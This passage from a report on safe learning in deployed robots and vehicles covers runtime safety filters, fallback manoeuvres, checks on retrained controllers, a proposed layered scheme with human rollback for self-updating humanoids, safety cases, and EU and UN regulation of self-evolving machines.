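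Yang and colleagues then ran controllers trained this way on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot avoided obstacles even when its speed command would have taken it into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where a robot with ordinary training stumbled. The paper gives no success rates for the real robot, so the trials show that the method can work on hardware but not how reliably.

A working filter checks every command from every version of the controller. Without it, the only evidence that a command is safe comes from tests of one version. Further learning could also erase the caution a robot acquired in training, as it can other skills. Where computing power allows, it seems better to train with both the filter and the penalty, then keep the filter during operation. SARA shield took an average of 0.41 milliseconds per check on a laptop processor, so computing power is unlikely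 to be the obstacle on a factory arm.

### What a supervisor can bound while a machine learns

Supervisors suit learning during operation because they treat every command the same way, whether it came from a random experiment, a wrong value estimate or a badly trained update. The BMW's random planner was in effect a controller that explored all the time.

The supervisor can also supply training data. In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network, and retrained the network during operation so that it would need fewer interventions. The case studies were a ground robot among obstacles and a controller for an artificial pancreas.

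The training data have to record what the filter did. Suppose the network outputs a command to move at 1 metre per second towards an obstacle, the filter reduces this to 0.4, and the task succeeds. If the training data credit the success to the original command, the network will learn to issue such commands more often and come to depend on the filter. Recording the command the robot carried out and penalising the intervention should both help. Engineers can also track how often the filter intervenes, since a rising rate would warn them of a bad update before anything goes wrong.

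Bad perception is a more serious problem, because a supervisor that uses the same measurements as the controller shares its errors. The RSS rule against starting to move in a dangerous situation would not have stopped the Cruise car if the supervisor had also wrongly located the woman beside the car rather than under it. A separate sensor helps only if it doesn't fail in the same circumstances, and two sensors above a car's bumper may both have no view of a person underneath.

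The supervisor also prevents only the harms its formula describes. A limit on distance or impact energy will not stop a robot from pouring hot tea over someone or bending a cable until it breaks. Learning can make such gaps more important, because a controller rewarded for speed will tend to work at the edge of what the supervisor allows, where any error in the formula matters most.

The formula can also become wrong when the machine changes. If the robot in the braking example learns to carry heavier parts, it may brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. The filter applies full braking 10 centimetres from the obstacle, but the robot would need 12.5 centimetres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 0.45 metres per second. Engineers can base the formula on the weakest braking they expect, but this makes the robot slower with every load. An overcautious supervisor also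 blocks many harmless experiments, and workers may be tempted to switch it off.

### Choosing the fallback

A supervisor can be no safer than the manoeuvre it falls back on, which has to suit the machine. Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the safe controller in one ground-collision avoidance system carries out a fixed roll and pull-up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

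Stopping is usually right for a robot arm, but not if the arm is already pressing someone against a table. SARA shield limits the impact during roughly the first half-second of contact. Thumm and colleagues added a separate reaction to a force sensor to limit the pressure after that. This reaction took up to a tenth of a second. A robot can also do damage by stopping halfway through a job, for instance with a soldering iron resting on a circuit board. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define an approved way out of each action, then test it by withdrawing, at random moments, the robot's permission to act. Tests that interrupt the robot only between jobs would not reveal damage caused by stopping partway through one.

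For a car, the best fallback can change from one second to the next. When the simulated car cut in front of the BMW, the BMW could wait a quarter of a second longer to swerve than to brake. Swerving therefore leaves the learned planner in control for longer, but the supervisor also has to verify that the shoulder is clear. Before the car pulls over after a collision, the supervisor likewise has to verify that moving is safe, which it cannot do if the car's sensors can't detect what is underneath the car, as in the Cruise crash.

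## Checking a changed controller before it returns to work

A supervisor limits the damage that a bad update can do, but catching the update before it runs a machine is better. Suppose a factory has 40 arms that insert cables, all with the same controller. Engineers have retrained the controller on the past week's records, and the new version seems faster. They must decide whether to install it.

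### From candidate to release

| Step | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of the change | Runaway training, a damaged file | A small change in a critical place |
| Test in simulation | Collisions and excessive force in simulated situations | Wear, odd parts and whatever else the simulator leaves out |
| Rerun protected safety tests | Loss of a rare but important skill | Loss of a skill that nobody listed |
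| Try it on a few machines | Differences between the simulator and real arms | Rare faults |
| Watch it in use | Slow decline, trouble with new materials | Harm that no sensor or inspection records |
| Go back to the old version | Any fault found after release, by ending it | Damage already done |

Engineers can measure how much an update changes the controller's parameters or its behaviour. Behaviour is the better guide, because a small change to one parameter can have a large effect when other parameters multiply it. To compare behaviour, engineers can feed 10,000 recorded situations to the old and new versions and measure the difference in the resulting movements. But if each update is allowed an average difference of half a millimetre, 20 updates in the same direction could shift the movements by 10 millimetres. The new version should therefore also stay close to the last version that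 engineers tested fully.

Engineers should test the old and new versions of the controller on the same simulated scenes. Suppose the old version fails in 100 of 10,000 scenes and the new one in 90. The new version may have fixed 40 failures and introduced 30 others. The engineers should look most closely at those 30 scenes, because the old version handled them correctly. If one of them involves a person's hand near the robot arm's gripper, they should probably reject the new version, even though it fails less often overall.

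Protected tests cover skills the arm seldom uses but must retain, such as releasing a cable that has caught on someone's sleeve. To show that a skill fails less than 1 per cent of the time, the arm has to pass about 300 runs in a row. Testing 20 protected skills at half a minute per run therefore takes one arm 50 hours. An unsafe candidate can also pass by luck. If each of 20 unsafe candidates has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Engineers who retrain until a candidate passes should reserve some tests for the final decision.

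Engineers then install the candidate on two of the 40 arms. At Neuromeka's pace, each arm makes about 500 insertions in an eight-hour shift, so the two together make about 1,000. A fault that occurs once in 500 insertions has an 86 per cent chance of appearing during the first shift. For a fault that occurs once in 50,000, the chance is 2 per cent in the first shift and 33 per cent after 20 shifts. The other arms keep the old version so that the engineers can compare the two under the same conditions, as Humanoid did. At least one of the trial arms should be well used, since new arms would reveal little about how the candidate performs with worn grippers.

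A car company can start with a safer trial, in which the changed controller receives the sensor data and calculates commands while the old version drives. The company can then see where the two disagree, but not where the changed controller's commands would have taken the car, so the trial can miss the kind of drift that affects controllers trained only on recordings.

Before the trial, engineers should also decide what will end it, such as force stops at twice the usual rate. Otherwise they can easily explain away bad results. The figures need to include later inspections, because both of Neuromeka's faulty joints had been recorded as successes.

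Going back to the old version of a controller requires restoring the settings and calibration it had when engineers tested it. The arm should be at rest during the switch, since the two versions may move it differently halfway through an insertion. If the factory has fitted new grippers since the old version was last used, that version may be more dangerous than the faulty one. Engineers also have to mark the faulty version's records, or the next round of training may reproduce the same fault.

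### A proposal for robots that change themselves

In this factory, people are in charge of every step. Nguyen and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of humanoid robots that keep improving after deployment, propose a similar sequence for robots that generate their own updates. It has five layers:

- A trust region limits how far a single update can change the robot.
- A verification gate tries out the update in a simulator or a world model.
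- A monotonicity check rejects the update if it weakens any protected safety skill.
- An alignment check compares the robot's goals with what its operator and users want, which matters most if the robot writes its own rewards.
- A human envelope lets people pause the learning, restore an earlier version and lock critical parts, such as a tested walking controller.

The robot adopts an update only if it stays within the trust region and passes the three checks. The human envelope applies throughout this process and is the only layer still available after the update is adopted.

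The trust region would allow smaller updates when the world model's predictions are less certain. If a technician fits a new gripper, the world model still describes the old one, so its predictions about grasping are uncertain. The trust region would then allow only small corrections to the robot's grasp, and larger ones as the robot collected data with the new gripper.

The survey proposes this scheme but reports no test of it as a whole. Most of its layers draw on published methods, but the monotonicity check is new. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly prevents updates from weakening safety-critical skills. That is a serious gap, given how much some retrained models forgot in earlier experiments.

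The layers would give less protection if they tended to fail together. If the trust region and the three checks each missed a fifth of bad updates independently, only about one bad update in 600 would get through. But several of them may rely on the same model of the robot's body. If that model still describes a new knee joint when the real one is worn, a dangerous gait could pass both the simulator check and the protected tests. In the worst case, all four layers would miss the same updates, and a fifth of bad updates would get through. The survey lists an outdated body model as a risk that researchers who study self-changing software agents have not had to consider.

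A monotonicity check also has to allow for chance. An unchanged robot that passes 97 of 100 tests one week may pass 95 the next, so a rule that rejects every drop would reject many harmless updates. If the rule lets each update score one point below the previous version, ten updates can lower the score by ten points. A fixed minimum score for each skill limits the total decline, provided the minimum is well chosen.

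To measure how often the protection fails over a robot's life, the survey proposes a safety-regression rate:

σ = (steps at which the robot is outside its permitted limits) / (all update steps)

σ is the share of update steps that leave the robot outside its limits, so 3 steps out of 200 give a σ of 1.5 per cent. A separate forgetting rate averages how far each skill has fallen below its best level. If a robot with 50 skills completely forgot how to stop for people but kept the others, its forgetting rate would be only 2 per cent, so it makes sense to measure safety separately. But σ gives the same weight to a robot that walks slightly too fast as to one that no longer stops. σ would be more useful alongside a list of which limits the robot broke and by how much.

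### Safety cases

A safety case explains why a machine is safe enough to use, which test results alone cannot do. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes it as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

A safety case for the cable arm might claim that the arm injures nobody because it stops before anyone can reach it. This claim would rest on three others, each with its own tests: the scanner detects people, the supervisor reacts within a tenth of a second, and the brakes work. None of these depends on the learned controller, so this part of the argument should still hold after retraining. Another part might claim that the arm never flicks a broken cable towards a worker. The evidence for that would come from tests of the learned movements, so engineers would need new tests after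 every update.

A company can justify updates more easily if it bases as much of the safety argument as possible on parts that do not change. But an update can affect whether earlier tests of those parts still apply, and this is easy to overlook. For example, if a new controller saves time by stretching a robot arm further out, brake tests done with the arm folded may no longer apply.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was one of its principal authors. A company has to state its claims, support them with evidence, consider long lists of known hazards and get an independent assessment, but it doesn't have to meet a set pass mark, such as a number of miles without a crash. It also has to check during operation whether its claims still hold. For example, if a company claims that its car overlooks a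 pedestrian less than once in a million encounters, two such errors in the first 100,000 encounters are strong evidence against the claim, even if nobody was hurt.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It also calls for an argument supported by evidence, and gives guidance on training data, testing learned components and monitoring them after release. Both documents help a company organise its evidence, but a well-organised argument can still rest on a wrong assumption. A safety case for the Cruise car could have included excellent tests of pulling over and still assumed that the car would detect where a person was after a collision.

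A safety case is hard to keep up to date when the controller keeps changing. If engineers need two eight-hour days to revise it and the controller changes every working hour, the safety case is always about 16 versions behind. The controller in AgiBot's fleet changed far more often than once an hour.

The company could instead argue that its process for checking updates is safe, but it would need to know how often the process makes mistakes. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 candidate updates a year, one in 200 is unsafe, and the checks miss 10 per cent of the unsafe ones. The machine would adopt an unsafe update about once every two years. Engineers can estimate the miss rate by submitting controllers with known faults. If they submit 30 and the checks catch them all, the miss rate is probably below 10 per cent, at least for faults like those the engineers thought of. This kind of safety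 case seems the most promising for a machine that keeps learning, but it requires far more evidence about the checks than the companies in earlier sections have published.

### Factory machines under European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, sets duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". It applies from 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until then.

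The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes itself during a learning phase. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions. This data must remain available for a year, and a log of safety software versions must remain available for five years.

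These rules allow learning in principle, but a company must show in advance that the learning will not lead to a hazard. This is feasible for a robot arm that adjusts its stiffness within a tested range. It would be much harder for a robot that retrains 300 million parameters, unless a separate system limits its speed, force and reach.

Six categories of product must undergo third-party assessment, according to a European Parliament summary, including self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A learned monitor that stops a robot arm when a person approaches could be in this category, but a controller that only learns to insert cables normally would not. The manufacturer can have an outside body examine the design, approve its whole quality system or inspect each machine. Approval of the quality system seems to suit frequent updates best, because it covers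 how the company makes changes.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it isn't clear whether the category covers a network that learned from data but doesn't change during use, like Neuromeka's monitor. Even if the category excludes it, a monitor sold separately would still be a device that detects people. The manufacturer can assess such a device itself only if it follows harmonised standards (European standards written to match the law) that cover all the relevant requirements.

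Machines already in use need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and whoever makes the modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine needs certain kinds of new protective measures as a result. A controller's learning would therefore not count if the manufacturer planned it from the start, which makes the original risk assessment very important.

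The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) kept the January date but changed how the machinery rules fit together with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

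This is simpler for manufacturers, but the machinery rules may apply for about 18 months without the additional AI requirements. Monitoring after sale is especially important for a machine that keeps changing, so the Commission has good reason to act before the deadline.

### What ISO 10218:2025 leaves open

ISO 10218:2025, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. It covers risk assessment, protective stops, limits on speed and force, and how reliable these safety functions must be. It does not include a procedure for approving a controller that has changed itself. Nguyen and colleagues find that robot safety standards in general are written for robots whose behaviour is fixed and certified before use, and provide no clear way to recertify a robot as it changes.

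A company can work within the standard by keeping the safety functions fixed and letting only the task controller learn. If the arm always stops before a worker can reach it, the path it has learned matters less. But the risk assessment for an installation also depends on the tool, the parts and the task. A robot that learns to throw parts into a bin instead of placing them there creates a hazard that the original assessment did not consider, even though every safety function still works. Someone has to notice that the task has changed, and the standard doesn't give them a way to measure that change.

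### Vehicle approval, software updates and recalls

The Machinery Regulation does not cover motor vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted international rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The other is a global technical regulation that other countries can adopt through their own laws.

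According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system and credible test environments, and must monitor their vehicles after release. Each vehicle must store safety-relevant data, and the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

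That approach suits software that changes often, because companies would soon train their software to pass a fixed set of tests. It also gives the auditors a lot of responsibility, since they have to judge an argument that the company knows far better than they do. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a final validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

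Another UN regulation, No. 156, covers software updates. The manufacturer needs an approved system for managing them and must determine whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority before releasing it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) also describes guidance on documentation, security and safeguards for over-the-air updates. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the old software or reach a safe state. This protects against an interrupted download, but not against a faulty controller that installs successfully.

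According to a document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, controllers in regulated systems do not train gradually in the field. Retraining produces a new version that the manufacturer has to validate, assess and release as an update. This describes current industry practice and is not in itself a legal ban on training in the field. It matches what Waymo and the other companies report.

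In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, without advance government approval of each vehicle type. The regulator, NHTSA, acts if it finds a defect. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for public views on the draft UN rules, partly to inform possible US rules. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect has five working days to report it and must repair the vehicles free of charge. An over-the-air update that fixes such a defect counts as a recall, and Cruise used one to fix its 950 cars.

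Recalls work well when every affected vehicle has the same fault. If 1,000 cars had each learned something different, the company would first have to find the ones that had learned something dangerous. A recall also comes after the defect has appeared on the road, and its remedy is another update, which may have faults of its own. The company is under pressure to release that update quickly, leaving less time to test it on a few cars first.

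### Three policies for learning in operation

The strongest argument for banning controllers from learning on the job is that people then use the same version that engineers tested. Every hour of work adds evidence about that version, and investigators can run it again after an accident. A ban gives up little where retraining on collected data works nearly as well as learning on the job, as Physical Intelligence's results suggest it sometimes does. A ban seems especially suitable for cars, which could cause a fatal crash before they had learned anything useful.

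A ban on changing controllers during operation still allows fast or careless changes at other times, so its value depends on the rules for updates. A company could obey the ban while collecting data all day, retraining overnight and installing a new version each morning. The Nashville engineers revised their software almost that quickly.

One policy is to let a machine adjust its own controller within limits approved in advance. The machine can then respond to wear or a new batch of parts straight away, without a new approval for every small adjustment. This works best with a few parameters that engineers understand. With three, they can test all eight combinations of the highest and lowest permitted values, along with a good sample in between.

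A large network has far too many parameters to limit individually, so the limits have to apply to the machine's movements. These limits have the same gaps as those a supervisor enforces. The European machinery rules are closest to this policy, since they require manufacturers to plan for how a machine will evolve and to keep it within a defined task and space.

If an independent reviewer must approve every update before anyone depends on it, a company can change as much of the controller as it likes. The case for requiring approval is strongest for large fleets, where one bad update can reach thousands of machines overnight. An independent reviewer is also under less pressure than the company to release a version that took months of work.

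Approval takes time, however. If each review took four weeks, a company that submitted one version at a time could release at most 13 a year, and an urgent safety fix would wait as long as a minor improvement. The company could restore the previous version or keep its cars off the affected roads while it waited. A reviewer with hundreds of versions to review may also start approving them without checking them carefully. The UN rules on software updates reduce this load by requiring only some changes to go back to the authority, but the manufacturer judges which ones.
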